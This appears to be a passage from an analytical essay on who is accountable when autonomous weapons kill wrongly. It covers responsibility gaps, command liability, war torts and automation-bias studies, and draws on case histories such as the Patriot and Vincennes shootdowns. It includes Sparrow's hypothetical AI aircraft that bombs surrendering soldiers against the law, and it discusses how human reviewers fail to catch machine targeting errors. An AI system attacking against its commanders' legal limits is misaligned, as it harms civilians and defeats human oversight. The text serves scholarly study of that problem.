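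Keeping the map current would also take a lot of work, as Carey acknowledges. A strip of front 10 kilometres wide and 25 deep contains 1,000 squares of 500 metres. If each square takes an officer one minute to review and the limits last two hours, more than eight officers must work without a break. Using two-kilometre squares reduces the number of squares to about 63, which one officer could review in about an hour. But then a single hospital restricts attacks across four square kilometres, and a commander in a hurry may be tempted to classify the square by its emptier parts.

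Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome having it draft maps for people to approve. The officer would then be approving a machine's proposals, much like the reviewer whom Carey distrusts, but would have minutes rather than seconds to decide.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) defend a similar division of labour. They start from mission command, in which leaders state the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and let subordinates choose the method. Commanders have long answered for decisions they delegated this way. But a drone can't be court-martialled, as a lieutenant who ignores the colonel's limits can, so the people around it have to carry its share of the responsibility as well as their own.

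### Weights that a commander sets

David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, would put more of the commander's judgement into the machine. In 2014 he chaired a commission which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to fight on land in line with the Geneva Conventions. Recent advances in AI changed his mind, as he explains in *Drone warfare with a moral code* (Engelsberg Ideas), which he adapted from a talk in June 2026.

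A person deciding whether to fire considers the likely military effect, the expected civilian casualties, the confidence in the identification and the consequences of waiting. Omand would have commanders weight each of these. The weapon would apply the weights and log them.

A simplified version, not Omand's own, shows how this could work. Let p be the probability that the target is what it appears to be, M its military value, C the number of civilians the attack is likely to kill and w the weight the commander gives each of those deaths. The weapon attacks only if pM − wC is greater than zero. With p = 0.8, M = 10 and C = 1, it attacks if w is 5 and holds fire if w is 10. After a wrong attack, investigators can look up w. Omand holds that the commander who set the weights is accountable, and he considers this one of the best arguments for his proposal, because it is extremely hard to reconstruct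 what a soldier was thinking during three seconds under fire.

The log would expose a commander who gave civilian lives almost no weight. But many mistaken attacks have a different cause. If the software estimated p at 0.8 for a van full of children, or put C at zero, the error was in an estimate the commander did not make, and a humane choice of w would not have prevented it. Responsibility then goes back to the people who trained and certified the software. Omand also describes the legal questions as trade-offs, but no military value makes a civilian a lawful target. A weapon would therefore need distinction built in as a fixed prohibition, with weights only for the remaining questions.

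### The person who deploys the weapon

All these proposals assume that the law can hold someone responsible for a strike even if they were not controlling the weapon at the time. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that it can. They were replying to Human Rights Watch, which had written that there was no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility for what a fully autonomous weapon does.

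Schmitt and Thurnher answer that a person still decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it. Someone who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them. An operator is also accountable for sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters into an area where the two mix, because that is an indiscriminate attack whatever the weapon then does. Commanders are criminally responsible too if they ordered the attack, knew it was coming and did nothing to stop it, or learned of it later and took no action against those responsible. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that people may have to make legally required judgements earlier than before, and see nothing unlawful in that.

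They call it "spurious" to suggest that designers could answer for war crimes, unless the designers built the system specifically to commit them. Santoro, by contrast, would hold a careless engineer to account. The two positions are compatible if they concern different penalties, because an engineer who ignored a known fault might lose a job or face a lawsuit without being a war criminal. But in that case the law of war does not itself support accountability for design, and Santoro has to rely on employment rules, contracts and military discipline.

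Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that humans "will always be accountable" for the use of autonomous weapons, but their examples show only that a court can always examine some person's decision. In each example, someone programmed the weapon to commit crimes, knew it was unsuitable or ignored what others were doing with it. A conviction also requires proof of the mental element. If a well-tested weapon fails in a way that nobody foresaw, it may be impossible to convict the officer who launched it, even if that officer is easy to identify.

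### Officials who sign in advance

American officials have often assured people that a human will always be in the loop. An essay in the magazine Providence points out that the Pentagon has never had such a policy for non-nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), instead requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it specifies who must approve a new weapon.

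Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same group must approve it again before the forces receive it, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the intended environment triggers a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The directive also requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

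The signatures identify who accepted the weapon, but those officials will know nothing about a truck it hits three years later. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the rules do not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes, and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a public announcement of a new text. The memorandum praises an "unbroken chain of command and accountability", but its section on accountability covers free speech, privacy and civil liberties and does not mention mistaken attacks. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth separately ordered the creation of a portfolio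 manager for unmanned systems.

Congress may write the approvals into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included them in its draft of the annual defence bill in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft includes the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" and would require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. The draft combines this accountability with checks, since it also requires human supervision and a way to stop the weapon. The Pentagon's testing office would verify that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If the office had too few testers, an investigator could learn from its certificate who signed it, but not much about whether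 the weapon was fit to use.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, has defence organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee how those organisations apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI. As in the American system, a victim's family could learn who was responsible for the general standard of care, but they would need separate records to learn who sent a particular weapon to a particular place.

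### Choices made before launch

Many opponents of autonomous weapons think such choices come too early to count as decisions to kill. In the subtitle of *Banning Autonomous Killing*, O'Connell asserts a legal and ethical requirement that humans make "near-time lethal decisions". Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, wrote that a human "should decide afresh" each time force is used, because otherwise killing becomes a mechanical process.

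In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, disagrees with Heyns. He argues that an autonomous weapon follows its programming and decides nothing, so the people who determined what kinds of target it would attack have already decided to kill. He also thinks that they decide better than people in combat, because they have time to consider alternatives and are less tired, frightened and angry. He would replace "meaningful human control" during the fight with "meaningful human certification" before it, in which people select a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon can attack it at least as well as human soldiers would.

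Heller shows that some human made a decision, but not that anyone decided about the particular person who died. Choosing "rocket launchers in the marsh" is a decision about a category, which for Heyns will never be enough, however calmly the colonel made it. Even if Heyns's standard is too strict, calm decisions rest on older information, so a planner with a week to think may know less about this morning's traffic than a frightened soldier at the roadside.

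Land mines show that distance in time can matter a great deal. The engineer who lays a mine chooses its place and trigger, often calmly, and the mine may kill a farmer's child twenty years later. More than 160 states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely for this reason. Carey's requirement that every limit expire after a fixed period is a reasonable response. The objection about delay has little force against a colonel who opened the marsh at four and whose drone struck at five. It is much stronger against Santoro's reliance on designers, who may finish their work years before anyone knows where the weapon will fly.

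Even a short delay can separate a commander's decision from the resulting death. According to Just Security, if a drone swarm arrives to find that the tank formation it was sent to attack has scattered, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility for an unlawful attack on a single tank.

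## The case that punishing individuals is not enough

The families in the colonel's marsh arrived after the last reconnaissance flight, and everyone had followed the rules, so under Carey's scheme nobody might be held responsible for their deaths. A third group in the dispute expects many such cases once weapons choose their own targets. They call this a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm but it would be unfair or unlawful to blame any person. Some of them conclude that armies should not use such weapons. Others would make states and companies pay, whether or not anyone is guilty.

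### Where the gap comes from

The term comes from *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel's computing centre. Matthias begins with ordinary machines. He argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. A machine's manual gives its user this control by describing what the machine will do. So a user who burns down the house with a candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

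Matthias argues that this arrangement fails when machines learn, because no manual can describe what a machine will later learn. He imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, along with how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If the rover drives into a hole, it does so without a command from the operator, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars. Some systems learn by trial and error while in use, so they cannot learn without making errors.

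Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. That is tolerable when a rover is lost, but much less so when a family is killed. His argument is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning after delivery. If the maker freezes the software before delivery, testers can at least measure how it behaves, though they can't test it on every road and with every kind of lorry.

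### Programmer, commander, machine

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft detects the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

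Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who was responsible or why. He accepts that blameless accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that would typically leave nobody to hold responsible for the people they kill.

He first considers the programmer, who is at fault if negligent but otherwise has two defences. The manufacturer may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army took the risk. The machine may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

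Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target and answers for the people they hit. Sparrow thinks this comparison may be good enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He argues that it fails for a weapon that really chooses its targets, because orders influence what such a weapon does but don't determine it. At some point a court would be punishing the officer for decisions she did not control.

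The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer, and he finds it hard to imagine a machine suffering because someone has docked its wages or destroyed it. If engineers built a machine whose suffering moved us as a person's does, it would also have a person's moral claims. Armies would then have to mourn its loss as they would a soldier's, even though they wanted robots to avoid losing soldiers.

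Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be blamed. He concludes that armies should not deploy the weapons, because either nobody answers for the deaths, which wrongs the victims, or an officer answers for something she could not control, which wrongs her.

The weak point in the case for a responsibility gap is the claim that the machine really chooses. Sparrow gives his imaginary aircraft internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and he says that weapons without such autonomy raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A drone that compares sensor readings with a stored profile lacks that autonomy, even though it may surprise its users, as a shell may. His argument does not apply to it, so the case for a gap has to rest on Matthias's more modest point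 that people cannot always predict what the machine will do.

Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the dilemma, but only until the pace of battle pushes armies to drop the requirement. He also doubts that approval always settles who is responsible. If a computer wrongly classifies an aircraft as hostile and a pilot fires on it, the pilot's decision was based on the computer's classification. The same doubt applies to an officer who approves targets from a targeting support system.

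### Risk, consent and groups

A commander does not have to foresee a particular mistake to be responsible for it. Suppose tests show that a drone attacks the wrong object once in 200 flights, and a colonel sends out 400. She should expect about two wrong attacks, even though she can't say where they will happen. That risk may be reasonable over an empty marsh and would be terrible over a market, but she chose it in both cases. She can also be held responsible for launching the drones if nobody has measured their error rate.

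This reply closes much of the gap for weapons like today's, but it does not cover a reasonable risk that turned out badly. The colonel can explain why she took the risk, but she doesn't deserve punishment for it. A gap therefore remains if victims are owed a culprit, but it need not if they are owed only an explanation and compensation.

Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold an officer responsible for what she could not control. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reply that she could agree beforehand to accept responsibility. A general or president would sign a "blank check", taking the blame and the praise for whatever the machines do, as a ship's captain does for the crew. Anyone unwilling to sign should not deploy the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens expect a signatory to insist on thorough testing, and they suggest asking serving officers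 whether they would sign.

If an official agrees in advance to take the blame for whatever a weapon does, that may make it fair to remove them from office. It does much less to justify prison, because criminal courts convict people for what they did and knew, not for what they agreed to answer for. The senior officials who approve American autonomous weapons already sign in advance, and such an agreement would attach a penalty to the signature. But the penalty would be a weak deterrent if they expected to leave office before anything went wrong.

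Others reply that responsibility need not fall on one person. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem because it already spreads responsibility across ranks. *AI and the future of IR* argues that formal organisations can bear moral duties, which today's AI systems cannot. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, would allow a person or institution to be held responsible for an act they did not commit, although she thinks governments are very unlikely to agree to this.

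An army or ministry can compensate victims, open its files and change its procedures, even after the officers involved have retired. But it cannot go to prison, and Champagne and Tonkens point out that fining a company works only because people lose money, and that when an army pays, those people are mostly taxpayers.

When a group shares responsibility, each member can also feel that it belongs to someone else. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, therefore proposes combining specific duties for named people with limits on deployment and audits whose test questions the developers haven't seen. He examined what each safeguard might have changed in eight cases from 1988 to 2025, and concluded that no single safeguard would be enough.

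### Can anyone prove that accountability is impossible?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that in some systems of people and AI programs, no way of dividing up responsibility can meet four requirements:

1. Only those who helped to cause an outcome bear a share of responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
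3. At least one share is more than trivial.
4. The shares add up to one.

The proof concerns a loop in which people and programs react to one another. Each program gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which rises the more it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and the more independent its beliefs are from the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that, for some joint outcomes, no member can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares of responsibility held by n members therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than one when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. For three members, the threshold is two-thirds. At Λ = 0.7, their shares add up to at most 0.9, leaving at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

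The result does not apply without such a loop. If software proposes targets, an officer approves or rejects them, and those decisions don't affect the software during that operation, the division can still work. A drone with no radio link after launch doesn't form a loop with its commander either, although this kind of weapon makes people worry most about a gap. The theorem fits better where software adapts to its reviewers' decisions while they are still reviewing.

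The second requirement is hard to accept. Someone who puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger can foresee the death with a probability of only one in six. If the stranger dies, the second requirement limits the shooter's share of responsibility to a sixth. The fourth requires somebody else to bear the other five-sixths, though nobody else did anything. So the requirements conflict even when no AI is involved. A court would hold the shooter fully responsible. In law, foreseeability helps decide whether someone is responsible, but it doesn't limit their share.

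The fourth requirement doesn't match legal practice either. Courts can hold each of several people fully responsible for one death, and sometimes they hold nobody responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that a total below one only raises the threshold, but that the impossibility disappears if the group as a whole can bear responsibility for what it caused.

A system that passes their test may still not reassure victims, because some of the responsibility can be assigned to programs. In a loop of one operator and two programs with equal foresight, their method assigns two-thirds of the responsibility to software. Their experiments on 3,000 randomly generated systems confirm that the mathematics is consistent but, as they acknowledge, not that real organisations fit it. The theorem gives reason to doubt that responsibility for every death can be divided neatly among individuals, but it does not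 rule out making a state pay in full.

### What courts could do

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic helped to produce, reviews criminal and civil liability. The weapon has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime and a court cannot convict it. A court could convict a commander who deliberately used the weapon to commit a crime, but such cases would be rare. Command responsibility, the rule that commanders must prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, is hard to apply when the weapon itself commits no crime. Even if courts overlooked this, the commander might not have expected the attack or been able to stop it.

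Human Rights Watch finds civil claims about as unpromising. They are expensive and need expert witnesses, and in the United States the armed forces and their contractors have broad immunity. A victim would also struggle to prove a defect, since a weapon can kill civilians while working as designed.

The review covers weapons without meaningful human control, which Human Rights Watch said did not yet exist. It therefore doesn't show that the colonel would escape punishment if she opened the marsh after reading reports of families there. Human Rights Watch also concedes that courts could convict people who had criminal intent. It still wants a ban because many other cases would not involve such intent and because it doubts that armies would respect limits on where they use the weapons. It recalls that supporters of cluster munitions used to say armies could fire them lawfully at targets in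 empty deserts, but even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas.

A ban would prevent the gap wherever states obeyed it. It would not compensate anyone whom such a weapon had already injured.

### The nearest person

Sometimes the wrong person takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are held responsible for a system they barely controlled, usually because they were the last to touch it. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

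Madeleine Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading led the operators to believe there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. Early headlines nevertheless attributed the accident to human error, meaning the operators' error.

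Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

As that case shows, a person in a crumple zone may be partly at fault. It is fair to penalise them for failing to do what they could have done, but not for the faults of whoever designed the screen or set the pace. An operator who approves each attack risks being blamed for others' faults, because the approval carries the operator's name, while the decision to give one person twelve drones may not appear in any record of the attack.

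Punishing such an operator would also deter very little. Suppose an operator receives fifty wrong proposals in a year, and would catch ten of them with full attention but only four otherwise. The threat of punishment could then prevent at most six attacks. Preventing the forty that the operator would miss even with full attention depends on the people who chose the software and set the workload, and they have less reason to change anything if the operator takes the blame. A frightened operator may also hide near misses that engineers need to know about.

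Punishing those people is more promising, because they have time to think and can change how the system works. Human Rights Watch counts deterrence among the purposes of punishment, but that is not evidence that punishment deters. Deterrence also depends on commanders expecting punishment.

### Making states and companies pay

The best-known alternative borrows from the law of accidents. Factories and railways injured many people without anyone committing a crime, and courts developed rules that made the owners pay. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed something similar for autonomous weapons in a 2016 article, *War Torts*. A state that used one would have to pay for serious violations of the law of war even if nobody had intended them or been reckless. In a 2022 article, she proposed that states also pay when lawful attacks harm civilians, whatever the weapon.

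Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, published on 13 November, calls for "enforceable obligations" for states that use unpredictable weapons and for liability for the companies that build them. His reason is that criminal liability depends on the intent behind a particular attack, while the operators of some drones choose only a category of target, as in the July attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. He also objects that the text the government experts adopted in Geneva gives the companies no responsibility. He does not specify who would pay for what, or what victims would have to prove. The two obvious forms of company liability are one that requires a defect in the weapon and one that does not.

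| Remedy | Who pays | What the victim must prove | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| War tort, 2016 version | The state that used the weapon | A serious violation of the law of war, but nobody's intent | Harm from lawful attacks; personal blame |
| War tort, 2022 version | The state that made the attack | That the attack harmed civilians | Personal blame; any finding that the attack was wrong |
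| Company liability for defects | The manufacturer | That a defect caused the harm | Harm from a weapon that worked as designed; the army's choices |
| Company liability without fault | The manufacturer | That the weapon caused the harm | The army's choices; personal blame |

If the colonel took every feasible precaution, there may have been no violation, and the families in the marsh would get nothing under the 2016 war tort. Under the 2022 version, they would be compensated because a drone killed civilians. They also would not have to argue about what the colonel should have known, an argument they are badly placed to win.

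Additional Protocol I already makes a state at war responsible for everything its forces do and liable to pay compensation for violations, even if no one is convicted. The main thing victims lack is a court or commission where they can enforce this, so a war tort would add little without one.

A company would respond to liability partly by raising its prices. Suppose it sells 1,000 drones, expects them to make five wrong attacks, and must pay $2 million for each. It could add $10,000 to the price of every drone and change nothing else. But if $4 million of extra testing would prevent three of those attacks, the company would avoid $6 million in payments, a net saving of $2 million. Liability therefore rewards better testing, at least where the company can find the faults. It works less well if the army sends a sound weapon over a crowded market, since the company would be paying for a choice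 it didn't make. Holding the company liable only for defects would avoid that unfairness, but it would bring back the problem of proof that Human Rights Watch describes.

Making the state liable puts the cost on the side that chooses where to fight. It would give a ministry a financial reason to prefer weapons that make fewer errors. That reason might be weak, because compensation may be small compared with the cost of the war, and a rich government could treat it as one more expense.

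Human Rights Watch has a deeper objection, that compensation without fault "is not the same as accountability", because victims are entitled to see the guilty punished. This is a good reason not to let payment replace prosecution, but a weak one for refusing payment when nobody is guilty. Crootof presents war torts as an addition to criminal law, so a court could still convict a colonel who ignored reports of families in the marsh, and the state could also pay their relatives.

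### Lawful is not enough

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Elke Schwarz argues that the search for "responsible AI" has shrunk to asking what would make a weapon comply with the law, though lawful conduct is not always ethical. In her account, being responsible means answering to other people, which means treating everyone an attack affects as a human being and not a data point. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) draws a related distinction between tracing a decision and accounting for it. A log may show which officer set a weapon's limits, but that officer may still not have to answer to anyone.

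The objection applies to compensation as well as to certificates and logs. A ministry could follow every rule and pay promptly without ever telling a family why their daughter died. Sparrow thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A war tort could meet part of that demand if each payment came with a public account of who decided what, and why.

Such an account would not fully satisfy Schwarz. She wants governments to ask, before they buy the weapons, whether what they are doing now is likely to make the future more violent.

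## Whether a person can catch a weapon's mistakes in time

Punishment and compensation come after somebody has died, so they would matter less if reviewers stopped most mistaken attacks beforehand. How much a reviewer achieves depends on how often they stop mistaken attacks and how often they stop correct ones.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a drone's software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are real targets and the rest are harmless. If it flags 90% of the targets and 2% of the harmless vehicles, it makes 45 correct proposals and 19 wrong ones. About 30% of its proposals are wrong, despite the low error rate, because harmless vehicles far outnumber targets.

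A reviewer then goes through the 64 proposals and rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the correct ones. On average, 40.5 correct attacks and 9.5 wrong ones go ahead. The reviewer has prevented 9.5 wrong attacks but also 4.5 correct ones, and the share of attacks that are wrong has fallen from 30% to 19%.

To do this, the reviewer must be able to tell the 19 wrong proposals from the 45 correct ones. The software has already picked out the harmless vehicles that look most like military ones. If the reviewer has only the same picture and looks for the same features, the wrong proposals will look as convincing as the right ones, and the reviewer will reject both at the same rate. Rejecting a fifth of everything leaves 36 correct attacks and 15.2 wrong ones, which is still 30% wrong. To get down to 9.5 wrong attacks this way, the reviewer would have to reject half of all the proposals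 and give up 22.5 real targets, which is no better than deciding by coin toss. Review regains some of its benefit if the person reads the picture differently from the software.

The share of attacks that are wrong also depends on where the software is used. Over a quieter road, where only five of the 1,000 vehicles are real targets, the same software makes about 4.5 correct proposals and 20 wrong ones. The reviewer who rejects half of the wrong ones would then approve about ten wrong attacks and four right ones. Most of the attacks would hit the wrong vehicle, even though the software and the reviewer are as good as before.

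### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot crew's radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired at the Tornado. Its transponder had a fault, probably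 a loss of power, that the airmen did not know about.

The error began well before that minute. The criteria in the Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fit those criteria. The crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The inquiry thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

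Commanders responded by having units keep their launchers on standby, apparently so that somebody would take a second look before a missile could be fired. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. In April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

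Several people had a chance to notice the mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the jet for an Iraqi missile. If they were all relying on the same false track, their agreement added little evidence that it was a missile.

Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that the army was trusting the automatic mode too much. He now thinks people are very poor at supervising automated systems, because almost nothing happens for long periods and then they must suddenly understand what is happening. A general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

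New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes how an American warship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both airmen ejected safely.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed and collected accurate data. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had believed a system that was wrong, the crew of the Vincennes misread this data and came to believe that the climbing airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

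*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, describes how this happened. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. An operator picked up a military identification signal, most likely from an F-14 on the ground there, and attributed it to the airliner. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable but missed it, partly because the control room was dark and the flight was late. When the captain asked about the aircraft, he used a track number that the computer had since given to an American jet far away. He was told that the aircraft was descending, which was true of that jet. The Department of Defense never fully explained the reports of a descent, and *The Vicennes incident* treats the track number mix-up as one possible explanation.

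After learning of the aircraft, the captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and a sharp turn had just thrown loose objects across the control room. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending.

The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. His radar showed it climbing steadily, and it gave off none of the signals he expected from a fighter. He did not pass this on to the captain of the Vincennes because he assumed that ship's more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture than his.

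The crew had correct readings of the aircraft's height and speed but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that it had, and that the crew rejected this correct identification, but the investigation contradicts them. In his endorsement of the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft.

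Crowe doubted that any single error was decisive, since an unidentified aircraft heading for the ship during a battle would have counted as hostile anyway. He may have been right, but a message from the Sides could have changed the captain's mind. Crowe also suggested that the ship's large displays should show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon promised to modify the displays and to give operators psychological tests.

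A general instruction to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped on the Vincennes, where the crew needed to look more carefully at what the machine was showing.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The number of accidents does not show how often reviewers fail, because nobody counts the mistakes they catch. Psychologists have tried to measure the failure rate by giving people wrong advice and recording how many follow it. The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias, and the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine is called algorithm aversion.

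An early large study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds to look at each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, 20% of people with the least background in AI changed their answer, compared with 25% of those with some background and 16% of those with the most. Half of the advice was right, so these figures show how easily advice sways people but not how many errors they catch.

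*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger effects. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They were then shown one of the images without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

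| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Suppose a person who judged like those in the laboratory reviewed the drone's 64 proposals, 19 of which were wrong. They would at first doubt about 14 of the wrong ones, but then drop their objections to eight and stop only six. They would also stop about five of the 45 right ones.

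That is probably too pessimistic. The participants could not go back and check the image, nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, and on average they were only about 55% confident in their own answers. They also thought the robot was intelligent. Deferring to a partner who seems more capable is reasonable when you are nearly guessing. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedure and call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

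Kahn and colleagues have since run the aircraft test on 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age. On the easier rounds, where looking carefully could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%.

Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials when the advice was right or the participant was already wrong. If people were about as accurate before the advice as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), then cadets gave up a correct answer roughly one time in ten when the AI wrongly contradicted them, and the public about one time in three. The study also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. That figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer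 and had nothing to change, so it is a poor measure of algorithm aversion.

The cadets' result is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training works. The gap between the cadets and the public remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and background in AI. However, the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who choose a military academy may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

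In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues, including a co-author from Britain's defence research laboratory, had 295 people judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Participants received guidance, half of which was wrong. They agreed with 76% of the right guidance and 43% of the wrong guidance, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they judged only 66% of the faces correctly, no better than the 67% in an earlier study without guidance, because the wrong guidance offset the benefit of the right guidance.

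A person can also make a good machine's results worse. If the guidance in that experiment had been right nine times in ten, and people had used it in the same way, they would have judged about 74% of the faces correctly, compared with 90% for the machine alone. People might trust a better machine more, but then they would also miss more of its remaining mistakes.

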